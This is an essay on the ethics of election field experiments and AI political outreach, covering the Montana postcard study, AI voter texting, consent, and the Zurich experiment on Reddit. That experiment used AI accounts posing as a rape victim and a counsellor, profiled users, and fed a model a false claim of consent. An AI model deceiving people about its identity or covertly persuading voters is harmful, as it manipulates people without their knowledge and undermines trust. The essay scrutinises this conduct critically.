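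In *The Risk of Over-Reliance on the Institutional Review Board*, the political scientist Michelson (2016) also thought the board would plausibly have exempted the Montana study. Michelson, who has run more than 300 field experiments, noted that board members are unlikely to know much about election law or Montana politics. Local officials or a nonpartisan group in the state might have warned the researchers about both.

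Lise Dobrin, an anthropologist who served on the University of Virginia's board, was more confident in the system. She told Talking Points Memo that a board would look very carefully at a study that might influence voters. Dartmouth's handling of the New Hampshire application is better evidence than a prediction, and it supports Johnson, although that study was smaller and did not use a state seal.

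Zachary Schrag, a historian who writes about research regulation, questioned whether the boards had jurisdiction. The rules cover data that researchers gather by intervening or interacting with individuals, and he argued that the Montana data did not clearly fit that description. Stanford, Dartmouth and Motl disagreed. Johnson replied that if this argument was plausible, the rules were inadequate for political experiments.

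Johnson wanted boards to protect communities as well as individuals, and he listed what was at stake for Montana. The state's Supreme Court rules on whether laws are constitutional and decides criminal and civil appeals. When the parties cannot agree on a chair for the commission that draws legislative districts, the court appoints one, who usually has the deciding vote.

He anticipated the reply that campaigns send such mailings all the time. Activists, he argued, try to influence an election because they care about its outcome, and elections exist to settle disagreements between such people. But the researchers tried to influence votes to study how votes can be influenced, and were willing to risk changing the outcome to do so. He added that they probably hoped to publish the study in a good journal, which matters for academic promotion.

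The distinction helps explain why the postcard offended people who were used to attack ads, but it is less convincing as a measure of danger. Activists want to tip the result, whereas researchers who don't care who wins have a reason to avoid tipping it, as these researchers tried to do. If a mailing did put the wrong judge on the court, its sender's sincere support for that judge would not reduce the harm to Montanans.

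Johnson did not say that all election experiments are wrong. In his 2018 article, he wrote that a postcard appealing to civic duty and naming no candidates, much like the Michigan letters, would have complied with Montana's campaign law. He added that it could still have changed vote totals and caused resentment. He recommended that every board require researchers to explain how a study could affect the wider community and how they would limit any harm. He also advised against further research with flyers in Montana while campaign practices there remained so contentious.

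### How other political scientists reacted

Some political scientists immediately condemned the study. Jennifer Lawless of American University called it malpractice and said that researchers have a responsibility not to affect election outcomes. Theda Skocpol of Harvard called it a lapse in judgment, but she also advised the state to "take a deep breath" before taking legal action.

Chris Blattman, who runs field experiments on poverty and violence, wrote that the more he thought about the case, the less he saw wrong with it. The law lets citizens and organizations give voters information, and he saw no compelling reason to deny professors the same freedom. He pointed out that the postcard, unlike most election mail, named its senders and its purpose. He suspected that nobody would have objected if the researchers had worked with a nonpartisan group already active in elections, even if they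 had designed its mailers.

A week later, in Good Authority's *Should political science research influence politics?* (2014), Blattman accepted that researchers need a good reason to intervene and that public outrage can damage other people's research. But he opposed a blanket ban and doubted that formal rules for the profession would prevent disasters, preferring to rely on review boards, professional norms and a free press. Montana is an awkward example for him because no board saw the study and the press reported on it only after the postcards had arrived.

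Other defenders questioned particular objections. Pepinsky (2014), in *It is Ethical to Randomly Allocate Ethical Things?*, imagined mailing every New Yorker a note stating the gender of the candidates for governor. He asked why, if sending the note and not sending it are both ethical, it would be unethical to choose between them at random. This is a good answer to people who object to random assignment itself, but many of the Montana critics thought it was wrong to send the Montana postcard to anyone.

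Thomas Leeper, another political scientist, argued that elections without party labels don't deliver the benefits their supporters hope for, so adding partisan information might do little harm. The Early Voting Information Center found his doubts plausible but replied that researchers still had no right to undermine a system Montana had chosen. Some Montanans were pleased to have the information. A columnist in the Flathead Beacon called the experiment odd but not evil and wanted to see the results.

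Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, agreed with parts of both sides. In a letter in Talking Points Memo's *The Hottest Thing In Political Science This Week!* (2014), he told officials in Montana and California to "chill out a bit" and warned against a witch hunt. He did not think anyone had acted maliciously, and he reserved judgment on whether the study was unethical. But he thought the people debating it had paid too little attention to the candidates, whom the researchers had made part of the experiment without their knowledge.

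He compared the study to one in which a researcher sends randomly chosen residents of a town a letter about the criminal records of the owners of its two pizza shops. The residents are the research subjects, but the owners could lose their businesses. He argued that a review board would have to consider the owners too, even if every fact in the letter was already public.

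## The view that live testing is justified because campaigns act anyway

Campaigns don't need a review board's permission to try to change votes. People who defend live testing argue that voters will therefore encounter persuasive AI systems whether or not anybody studies them. In their view, a study that randomly varies who gets the systems' messages adds little influence, and it lets the public find out what the messages do.

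### AI texting in the 2026 elections

Campaigns already use AI to text voters on a large scale. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, Defend Our Courts, a group that supported the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. An AI assistant from Convos, a startup, answered anyone who wrote back, using only material the group had supplied. More than 10,000 people wrote back, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

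One of the texts introduced the sender as "a virtual assistant", so attentive readers could tell they would be talking to a machine. The text offered to answer questions about Taylor's record "and why it matters". That hints at a preference, but the quoted wording does not state that the assistant was there to help Taylor.

Taylor won by a wide margin. Deseret News reported that the conversations took place over less than three weeks and that the assistant had learned Taylor's voting history and policy positions. Neither outlet mentions a control group, and their counts of texts and replies cannot show whether the assistant changed any votes.

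Convos worked on ten campaigns in 2025 and hoped to work on more than a hundred in 2026. By July it was about halfway to that goal, according to *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026). A competitor, Vector Political, had sent two and a half million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. One of its partners, Marty Santalucia, put the response rate at 5–10%, but those totals imply about one conversation per hundred texts, similar to the rate in Wisconsin. A third company, Akillion, lets campaigns train their own bots to discuss subjects such as policing and taxes.

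Some vendors have also tried phone calls. Swenson's *Congressional candidate's voter outreach tool is latest AI experiment* described Ashley, an AI caller that a Democratic candidate in Pennsylvania used ahead of the 2024 elections. In a test, Ashley described the candidate's positions accurately but gave false information when the conversation went off topic. In April 2026, a Republican operative told Axios, for *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, that persuasive AI phone calls were coming in that party's campaigns.

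A few days before the November midterms, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported that a growing number of campaigns were using AI to text voters. One was the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who was "personally pretty against AI" but thought a chatbot could help people feel the campaign was listening to them.

California and North Dakota require campaigns to say in the first message that the recipient is talking to a virtual assistant, but no federal rule does. Convos encourages its clients to say so anyway. Its co-founder Andrew Missey told Campaigns & Elections, for its article *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, that some people talk for longer when they know they are texting with an AI, though he called the evidence anecdotal.

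### What voters would have received anyway

Susan Hyde and David Nickerson, political scientists who have written about research with non-governmental organizations, argue that a study should be compared with what its subjects would have received without it. The choice of comparison matters a great deal in a case like Wisconsin, where Defend Our Courts was going to send voters a million unrequested political messages whatever researchers did. An experiment there would add those messages only if it were compared with a spring in which nobody texted voters.

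If a partner experiment had randomly left out 110,000 of the 1.1 million voters, the other 990,000 would still have received the same texts. At the actual reply rate, the study would have prevented about 1,000 conversations and caused none, slightly reducing the amount of persuasion in the election.

Humphreys (2011), in *Ethical Challenges of Embedded Experimentation*, calls a version of this reasoning the "spheres of ethics" argument. Under this argument, a researcher's partner organization may act ethically by the standards of its own sphere, such as politics or policing, even where those differ from a university's. If adding research makes the partner's action no worse, the action is still ethical, even if researchers could not ethically have done the same thing alone.

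Humphreys, a political scientist who runs such experiments, applies the argument to a hard case. A police force that already uses water cannons on protesters asks a researcher to help randomize their use, perhaps by using them less at some protests. The protesters have not consented, but the police use water cannons anyway, and it is arguably better to know the cannons' effects. Good Authority's *How to make field experiments more ethical* adds that a genuine partnership has "no guinea pigs", because the research follows the intervention rather than the reverse.

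But a study often changes what the partner does. Humphreys imagines a charity that plans to give $100 each to 1,000 needy families. A researcher wants a larger effect to measure, so the charity instead gives $200 each to 500 families chosen at random. Taking part harms nobody, so a review board that looks only at participants may see no problem, but the other 500 families get nothing because of the study.

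He also describes a study of advertisements about corrupt politicians. A second organization wants to run similar advertisements in the control areas. This would ruin the comparison, so the researcher has a professional reason to keep those voters uninformed.

A political scientist studying AI outreach might likewise be tempted to ask a campaign to send more messages, concentrate them in fewer places or hold back a planned follow-up. Hyde and Nickerson's comparison would then count against the study, because voters would have received something else if it had not taken place. Slough uses the same comparison to work out the most votes that an experiment run with a partner could change.

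Another common defence is that randomization only shares out something scarce. Humphreys thinks this defence is weak for information, which costs little to give to one more person. A charity with a good AI voter guide could probably offer it to everyone, so it would have to justify withholding the guide from a control group by what it expects to learn.

If a conversation with the assistant made people five percentage points more likely to vote, the roughly 9,000 people who replied in the hypothetical Wisconsin study would cast 450 extra votes. This would raise turnout among all 990,000 recipients by less than 0.05 points. If about half of the voters turned out, chance alone would typically produce a gap of 0.16 points between the groups, more than three times as large. The study would be nearly harmless, but it would also fail to detect the effect of the conversations.

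A better test would randomize people after they replied, giving half of them the assistant and half a link to the campaign's website. With 5,000 people in each group, a five-point effect would be easy to detect. However, half of the people who had asked a question would not get the answer they would have got without the study.

### The A/B illusion

People may dislike the idea of an experiment even when it gives nobody anything objectionable. Michelle Meyer, a researcher at the US health system Geisinger, has called one form of this dislike the *A/B illusion*. People accept either policy A or policy B for everyone, but object when somebody randomly assigns half of them to each to find out which works better.

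In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) give the example of Pearson, an education company that added encouraging messages to its software at randomly chosen schools. The public condemned the test, although nobody seems to have objected to the old software, which offered no encouragement. The students who got no encouragement attempted more problems, so giving the messages to everyone might have made the product worse.

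Meyer and colleagues examined the reaction in 16 studies with 5,873 people. Each participant read about one decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In the first study, a hospital director wanted to reduce deadly infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. The average rating was 3.93 for printing the precautions on every doctor's badge and 4.35 for hanging posters in every room, but only 2.74 for an experiment that compared the two.

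The pattern also appeared among health professionals, and in a story about a clinic where patients already got one of two drugs depending on which doctor was free. About 18% of the people who rated an experiment complained that patients or others had not consented or been told. Fewer than 1% of those who rated a policy made this complaint, although nobody in those stories had consented either.

Meyer and colleagues then tried seven scenarios outside hospitals. The last column of this table adds together the objections to the two policies.

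| Scenario | Objected to A | Objected to B | Objected to the experiment | A plus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 21.2% | 24.3% |
| Self-driving cars | 11.5% | 19.0% | 28.0% | 30.5% |
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 36.8% | 38.8% |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4% | 9.9% | 16.7% | 19.3% |
| Reducing poverty | 24.0% | 10.7% | 35.0% | 34.7% |
| Teachers' well-being | 12.1% | 27.8% | 31.7% | 39.9% |
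| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 21.9% | 39.5% |

In every scenario, more people objected to the experiment than to either policy, though for basic income the difference could easily be due to chance. But the last column suggests another explanation. *Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) illustrates it with a host who serves either a dairy dessert or a peanut dessert at random. If 30% of the guests can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, 60% will object because they can't eat one of the desserts, though none of them dislikes experiments.

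On this view, a fair test compares the experiment with whichever policy each person likes less. Each of Meyer's participants had rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues asked 99 new people to rate both policies in each scenario and used their answers to pair up the original ratings realistically. The experiments averaged 3.48 and the policies people liked less averaged 3.44, so these seven scenarios showed no sign of aversion to experiments. Dietvorst and colleagues criticized the hospital stories on other grounds, for instance that only the director who ran the experiment knew of two ways to save lives and held one back from each patient.

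A team that included Meyer replied in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020) with five studies in which 1,955 people rated two policies and an experiment comparing them. In all but the study on self-driving cars, people rated the experiment lower, on average, than the policy they liked less. Overall, 24% of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy, which the dessert example cannot explain. But while 44% ranked the experiment as the worst option, 37% ranked it as the best.

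In 2023, Nina Mazar and two colleagues repeated one of Meyer's studies exactly and got the same result, but their six studies with altered wording and questions gave mixed results. Christian Elbæk, one of the colleagues, said in Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* that the original studies were far too narrow to support a general claim. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that Mazar's team had changed so many details together that nobody could tell which mattered. It seems that some people do object to experiments as such, but that how many do so depends heavily on the situation and the wording.

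This attitude may affect what governments do. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises*, an article about Norwegian government agencies, reports that the agencies found it easier to introduce programmes on a large scale, even when their effects were uncertain, than to phase them in so that researchers could study them.

None of the published scenarios involved an election, but the illusion would be a serious mistake in one. If the texts work at all, texting a whole state changes more votes than texting half of it, so anyone worried about the election result should fear texting everyone without a test more than running the test. This argument does not apply to people who think nobody should send the texts, just as many critics thought nobody should have sent the Montana postcard.

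### Private results and public ones

Campaigns have good reasons to learn what works but few to tell anyone. Santalucia told Javaid that clients who use AI texting avoid publicity partly because they don't want to share their "secret sauce" and partly because they are unsure how the public will react. Convos gives its clients detailed information about the questions and frustrations that come up most often in conversations, but voters learn almost nothing about how well the assistant works on them.

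Open research can correct some of this imbalance. Sweeney and Visnaw, in *Efficacy of Text Messaging in Activating Hard-to-Reach Voters*, tested whether a single text, with no AI involved, would prompt inactive voters to update their registration. In Ohio, 5% of the people they texted did so, compared with 4% of those they didn't text. In Rhode Island the figures were at least 10% and 9%. Anyone can use these results to judge a vendor's promises about texting.

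In 2023, Minali Aggarwal and colleagues published a much larger trial that covered most of a real advertising campaign. The $8.9 million campaign aimed to defeat Donald Trump in the 2020 presidential election and showed social media advertisements for eight months to voters in five closely contested states. The trial included two million people whom the campaign considered persuadable and randomly kept some of them from seeing the advertisements.

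The researchers found no evidence that the programme changed turnout overall. It seems to have raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. The drop could easily be due to chance, and the 0.7-point difference between the two groups was only just statistically significant.

This case is close to ideal for defenders of live testing. A political organization was already spending millions to influence these voters, and the trial let the public see how little effect the money had. The trial also showed that some opposing voters may have stayed home, a side effect that a campaign might prefer not to advertise. If the test had been private, only the people who paid for it would have learned the results.

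AI texting raises questions that would suit the same kind of study. Missey's impression is that people talk for longer when they know they are texting a machine. If that is right, disclosure laws do campaigns little harm. Convos could test this by randomly varying the opening text in states that allow it, but legislators would benefit only if somebody published the answer. The company would have to agree to publication before the results come in, because otherwise it could release only the flattering ones.

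### Objections and replies

The simplest objection is that a practice does not become right because many campaigns use it. People in the texting business disagree about using generative AI to communicate with voters. Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly, told Javaid that it is unethical, though disclosure would make it a lot better. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which works for progressive groups, thinks the risks outweigh the benefits, partly because a chatbot may give voters false information.

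Defenders can answer that measuring what a campaign does makes matters no worse, even if the campaign itself is wrong. This is convincing when a researcher only removes some names from a list at random and publishes the results. It is less convincing when a university's involvement makes a dubious project look respectable, or when the researcher supplies the idea, the wording or the money. The defence does not apply to Michigan's letters or Montana's postcard, which existed because researchers wanted to study them.

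Humphreys accepts that the argument needs a legitimate partner. Without one, researchers could use it to justify the experiments that research ethics exist to prevent. He also admits that this leaves the argument incomplete, because somebody must judge the partner's conduct by more than the partner's own standards.

Research can also improve the tools it studies. Gerber and colleagues expected campaigns to copy their shaming letters. An experiment that identified the most persuasive instructions for a chatbot would be at least as easy to copy, and its effects would reach far beyond the people who took part. Comparing the study only with what its subjects would have received anyway leaves out this harm.

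Defenders of live testing usually reply that campaigns will find the best instructions anyway, and that publication at least gives every side the same knowledge. Well-funded campaigns that run their own tests will find them, but smaller ones may not, and publication would give those campaigns a stronger tool free. Who benefits also depends on the research question. A study of how often a chatbot misleads voters, or whether they notice a disclosure, mostly helps voters and regulators, while a contest to find the most persuasive script mostly helps people who want to persuade.

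Critics also point out that campaigns are accountable to voters in a way that laboratories are not. A candidate whose chatbot annoys or deceives people can lose votes, but voters cannot remove a professor or a technology company. A professor or company based in another state also will not be governed by the winner.

This is truer of a candidate's own campaign than of much of American politics. Taylor's campaign told Wisconsin Public Radio that it could not control what outside groups did in the race. Voters who resented the texts could vote against Taylor, who had not sent them, but not against Defend Our Courts. The secrecy that Santalucia describes weakens accountability further, since voters cannot punish a candidate for using a tool they don't know about. Researchers can at least put their names on a study and publish its design beforehand, which lets voters object to the study but not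 stop it.

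## The view that nobody should be tested on without consent

Publishing an experiment's design lets voters object to it, but people who put consent first think each voter should also be able to refuse to take part. They start from the Belmont Report's principle of respect for persons. In their view, a test wrongs anyone who never agreed to be in it, because somebody else has decided to use them, even if the test was harmless, the message was true and the right candidate won.

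### McDermott and Hatemi's case

McDermott and Hatemi modelled their 2020 article on one from 1966, in which Henry Beecher exposed unethical medical experiments at leading universities and government agencies. The subjects of those experiments had often not agreed to them. Beecher's article eventually led to federal rules on informed consent, according to Brown University's *Field research has changed, and so should ethical guidelines, Brown professor says* (2020).

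McDermott and Hatemi thought field experiments needed similar ethical scrutiny. They complained that researchers intervene in public life without consent or notice, and routinely fail to follow up with or debrief the people they harm.

The usual defence is that such studies pose minimal risk. McDermott replies that the guidelines behind that judgement are decades old and were written without social media or experiments on huge numbers of people in mind. A researcher who mails 100,000 letters cannot see a recipient become upset, as a researcher in a laboratory could. Unless somebody follows up, the claim of minimal risk goes unchecked. The academics who make it also have an interest in its being accepted, since they are under great pressure to publish striking results quickly.

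The two scholars would still allow large field experiments, but they want universities, journals and professional associations to enforce existing norms and add requirements for studies that affect whole populations. McDermott compares a careful individual researcher to somebody who buys a Prius: it helps, but governments still need to shut down coal-fired power plants.

Their case would be stronger if it separated the complaint about harm from the complaint about consent, which has to hold even when nobody is hurt. McDermott says that some experiments have changed election outcomes, but Brown University's account names no such election, and the claim would be very hard to prove. The account also describes studies of financial aid in which people who got no money became homeless. Both examples concern harm, which consent would not always prevent. Even if everyone who received a political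 letter had agreed to get it, the letters could still change who governs their neighbours.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members, announced that researchers from the University of Zurich had been experimenting on its users. Users of the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. The researchers wanted to know how often AI could earn a delta.

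Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025) reports that the experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports more than 1,700 AI comments. Some accounts claimed identities relevant to the argument. One posed as a male rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor, and a third as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

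For some replies, the researchers used a second AI model to guess the user's sex, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts, then gave those guesses to the model that wrote the argument. Vice's *AI chatbots secretly ran a mind control experiment on Reddit* describes the second model as a separate bot that scanned people's profiles. In their instructions to a model, the researchers falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

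In a draft of their findings, the researchers reported that personalized replies earned a delta about 18% of the time and generic AI replies about 17%, compared with about 3% for replies by people. A delta shows what someone was willing to concede in public that day, and the change of view may not last. Still, the gap is large. The researchers wrote that no user had voiced a suspicion that their accounts were using AI, but Reddit's spam filters eventually hid the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of an early news report.

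The university later said that a faculty ethics commission had warned the researchers that the project was exceptionally challenging. The commission advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers broke the forum's rule against AI comments. The moderators said that the researchers had also switched to personalized arguments without consulting the commission again.

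The researchers told the moderators about the experiment after it was over. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The commission replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning but that it had no power over publication. It added that the project yielded important insights and that the risks, "e.g. trauma etc.", were minimal, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

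Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company was considering legal action. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university then told reporters that it was investigating and that the results would not be published. It said the researchers had made that decision themselves. The commission planned stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments.

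The researchers had a serious defence. They had chosen a forum where people ask for arguments against their own views, and they read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless. They apologized for breaking the rule but thought the subject was important enough to justify it. They said they could not have run the study if they had told users about the AI, because people may react differently when they know they are arguing with a machine. They also pointed out that anyone could already use the same technology to do worse things, such as manipulating elections. On this argument, researchers can measure the danger only by testing people who don't know about the test.

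Even if volunteers could not supply the same evidence, other parts of the defence are weak. Users had asked for arguments from other people, under rules that excluded AI. The researchers' checks for harm also let through comments in which an AI claimed to have survived rape. This suggests that the researchers were looking for insults and dangerous advice, and did not count the lie itself as a harm.

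This experiment became the reference case for AI because it contained most of what people fear from AI in a campaign: accounts that pretend to be fellow citizens, arguments fitted to a guess about the reader's politics, and users who don't notice. A small team did this without the forum's cooperation. The experiment didn't involve an election or measure votes, but someone could repeat it in an election by changing only the topic.

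### Three separate wrongs

The Zurich researchers did three different things to the forum's users, though critics tend to condemn the experiment as a whole. They made users research subjects without asking, deceived them about whether they were talking to a person, and used their old posts to infer personal traits that the users had not offered for that purpose.

Studying people without consent, deceiving them and misusing their personal data can each happen without the others. The plain civic-duty letter in Michigan involved no AI and no invented sender, but the households had not agreed to be studied. A campaign that puts an unlabelled chatbot on its website deceives voters without doing any research. A party could have a model guess voters' religion from their posts and then send a human canvasser to the door. Many people would resent that use of their data, even with no experiment and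 no AI in the conversation.

These problems also need different remedies. Clearly labeling an AI system ends the deception about whether people are dealing with a machine, but it does not mean they have consented to an experiment. A consent form does not excuse researchers who collect more data than it describes. The profiling in the Zurich experiment is hard to defend even by its results, because personalized replies did barely better than generic ones. The researchers could not have known that in advance, however.

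The forum's moderators made a similar distinction. They cited as an acceptable alternative an OpenAI test that used a downloaded copy of the forum's posts to measure how persuasive its models were. OpenAI did not ask each person whose posts it used, but it also did not insert AI into their conversations. A moderator told Retraction Watch that the Zurich team differed because it had not asked first and had manipulated members instead of just observing data.

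### What people object to

Surveys can show how many people mind being tested on, but not whether they are right to mind. Schwartz, in *Are Research Ethics a Question of Public Opinion?*, doubted that opinion surveys were the best way to take research subjects' views into account. Desposato (2018), in *Research Ethics and Public Opinion*, agreed that popularity does not make a practice ethical, and noted that Nazism and segregation had been popular. But researchers who never tell their subjects about a study cannot ask them whether they mind, and a survey can partly substitute for asking.

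In 2015 Desposato surveyed 3,000 American adults and almost 1,600 political scientists. Each read about a researcher who sends flyers to registered voters and observes what they do. In some versions the voters had agreed to take part, and in others they never knew about the study. Depending on the version, the flyer reminded the voters to floss or to vote, or told them about a candidate's drink-driving offence. Participants rated how acceptable the study was from 1 to 7, and members of the public also said how they would feel about having been in it.

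| Topic of the flyer | Would rather not have been in it, with consent | Would rather not have been in it, without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Flossing | 14% | 29% |
| Reminder to vote | 16% | 20% |
| Candidate's drink-driving | 30% | 46% |

The share of the public who found the study at least somewhat acceptable fell from 72% to 55% when there was no consent. Scholars' average rating fell from 5.33 to 3.48, a larger drop than the public's, which went from 5.27 to 4.47. The number of people in the experiment made no clear difference to either group.

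These figures support the consent-first view on messages about candidates, which nearly half the public would rather have avoided. They support it much less on turnout reminders, where skipping consent added only four percentage points. Resistance may be greater in practice, because people who join survey panels have already shown they don't mind research very much.

*Using citizen voice to evaluate experiments on politicians*, a UK study, found strong public approval for experiments on members of Parliament, whether or not the researchers deceived them or obtained their agreement beforehand. Citizens were glad to see their representatives take part. This approval may not extend to experiments on voters, because it is easier to approve of a test on somebody else, and people may think that answering strangers is part of an MP's job, a duty voters don't have.

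None of the evidence above deals with AI. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people each in the US and the UK to name an issue they cared about. Participants then imagined that a campaign on the other side of that issue had invited them to a conversation. The study randomly varied whether the conversation was meant to inform or persuade, and whether it was with a human campaigner or an AI chatbot. The table shows how much persuasion and AI each changed the average answer on seven-point scales.

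| | Persuading instead of informing (US / UK) | AI instead of a human (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
| Perceived threat to freedom | +0.87 / +0.79 | +0.19 / +0.27 |
| Negative view of the organization | +0.38 / +0.40 | +0.55 / +0.48 |
| Willingness to take part | −0.18 / −0.23 | +0.02 / −0.03 |

Using AI reduced the acceptability of the outreach about as much as trying to persuade people did. People felt that persuasion threatened their freedom far more than AI did, but they judged the organization behind the outreach more harshly for using AI. They were no less willing to talk to the chatbot than to a person. The negative effect of combining AI and persuasion was no larger than the sum of their separate effects, and in the UK it was smaller on several measures. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected AI to make persuasion seem even worse.

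Every participant knew whether the campaigner was a machine, so the study cannot show how people react when they discover a deception. It does suggest that labeling the AI would not satisfy everyone, because people disliked AI outreach even when it was disclosed. It also shows that people judge a conversation differently when they know a machine is conducting it, so hiding the AI deprives them of a fact they would use.

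### What research adds to ordinary political speech

Nobody needs a voter's permission to send them a leaflet or knock on their door, and Blattman saw no compelling reason to deny professors the same freedom. Sexton, in *What does informed consent mean when conducting a field experiment*, notes that informed consent was developed for medicine and later psychology, and is hard to apply outside them. A doctor who gave a patient an untested drug without consent would be committing assault, which is not true of someone who sends a leaflet.

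One answer is that research gives people a role they cannot decline. A voter can ignore a campaign's letter by throwing it away, but a voter who throws away a letter sent as part of an experiment is still being studied, because the researcher will check whether that person voted. This is true even of the control group. The researchers in Michigan also checked whether people in households that got no letter had voted.

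This difference is real, but it is small when the researcher uses only public records and publishes only averages. Campaigns look up the same records and test messages on voters. If counting people without their permission is a serious wrong, campaigns commit it constantly, yet most people who object to academic experiments don't seem to think campaigns should get consent before sending leaflets.

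The strictest version of the view would also require consent from voters whom a partner experiment only leaves off a campaign's texting list. It is odd that a researcher would need permission not to send someone a political text. A few of these voters might have wanted the text, but it is hard to see who else has been wronged.

A better argument for treating researchers differently from campaigns is that universities accept public money and trust on the understanding that they won't experiment on people without their consent, and no party has made such a promise. Voters also know that a campaign wants something from them and can discount what it tells them, but they don't expect a stranger who argues with them online to be collecting data for an article.

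But much of the force of that last point comes from the deception. Users would still have had good reason to be angry if a marketing firm had run the Zurich accounts to sell a product, without doing any research. If the researchers had labelled every account as an AI and dropped the invented lives, many users would probably have found the experiment irritating at worst. The lack of consent to research seems to have been a lesser wrong on Reddit than the deception.

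The view that nobody should be tested on without consent is convincing as a strong presumption but less so as an absolute rule. Researchers should have to explain why they cannot ask for consent, and the explanation should meet a higher standard when the message favours one side. Deceiving people about who or what is talking to them needs a separate and much stronger justification. Asking each voter for consent does little to protect them when the message is an honest turnout reminder from a named sender and the results identify nobody.

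### Substitutes for individual consent

Researchers have suggested several ways to get some of the protection of consent without telling people exactly what is being tested. In one, volunteers join a long-term panel and agree to be in experiments without learning the details or dates. A researcher might ask people in August whether they would accept some political messages before November as part of a study. Those who agree know they are research subjects but cannot tell which letter or chatbot is the test.

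Such a panel would suit experiments on AI tools that people use for months. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbots for eight weeks. One version argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that it was meant to persuade. It moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. A researcher could ask panel members to agree in advance to use a chatbot that may behave in ways they won't be told about until afterwards.

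Advance consent is weak because it can be worded to cover almost anything. Somebody who agrees to "undisclosed messages" has not clearly agreed to talk with an AI posing as a rape victim. The agreement would have to set limits, such as no invented identities and no inferences about health or religion, and people would need an easy way to leave.

Another substitute for consent is to ask people who resemble the subjects whether they would take part. If almost all of them say yes, the researcher assumes that the subjects would have agreed too. But people who would agree cannot consent for those who would not. Desposato found that about 80% of the public did not object to being in a study of turnout reminders without their consent. At that rate, a study that mailed reminders to 100,000 people would include about 20,000 who would rather have been left alone.

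Desposato also asked the public and scholars about a scenario in which a researcher poses as a private citizen and asks people for information. They found the study no more acceptable when the researcher told people about it afterwards and let them withdraw their data.

Later disclosure is also hard to time in an election. Telling voters before they vote may change their behaviour and spoil the measurement, but if the researcher waits until afterwards, people can delete their data but cannot take back a vote. Debriefing is still worth doing because it corrects false beliefs and lets people report harm that the researcher missed, but it cannot replace permission.

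Researchers might instead seek consent from a community, following a model from American emergency medicine. Doctors who want to test a treatment on unconscious patients can publicize the study locally beforehand and let people opt out. An election researcher could do the same through newspapers and a website, and leave out anyone who objects. But doctors do this because they cannot ask an unconscious patient for consent, whereas researchers can contact voters and ask them. People who miss the announcement would also enter the study without having chosen to.

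Straub and Burton (2025), in *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media*, want researchers, platforms and users to govern experiments together, because earlier calls for new guidelines have had little lasting effect. The Zurich case suggests that this can work on a forum, because the moderators of r/changemyview had helped other researchers who asked first. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, condemned the Zurich experiment but defended open experiments that serve the public.

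Frazer, in *What Tom Coburn Got Right*, goes further and argues that political scientists owe the public "a civic, collective analogue" to informed consent, because the public is both the subject and the patron of their research. It is less clear who could give this collective consent. Members of a forum join under its moderators' rules and can leave if they dislike them, but a county's voters have no equivalent. The officials who might speak for them are often candidates or allies of one, and a citizens' panel that approved a study would be agreeing on behalf of neighbours who had not chosen the panel.

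## The view that outsiders should not experiment on an electorate

Some critics would object to an election experiment even if every subject had agreed to it and the experiment could not have changed the result. They think an election belongs to the people who will live under its winner, and that anyone who runs an experiment in it wrongs those people as a group.

*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports a field experiment in which researchers encouraged Americans to follow particular creators on platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube during the 2024 campaign, and paid some participants to watch. All the participants had given informed consent and could withdraw without penalty. Because they were few and lived all over the country, the researchers concluded that the study could not plausibly have affected any election result. Anyone who still objects to the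 study needs a reason other than a lack of consent or a changed result.

### What can be wrong when the result stays the same

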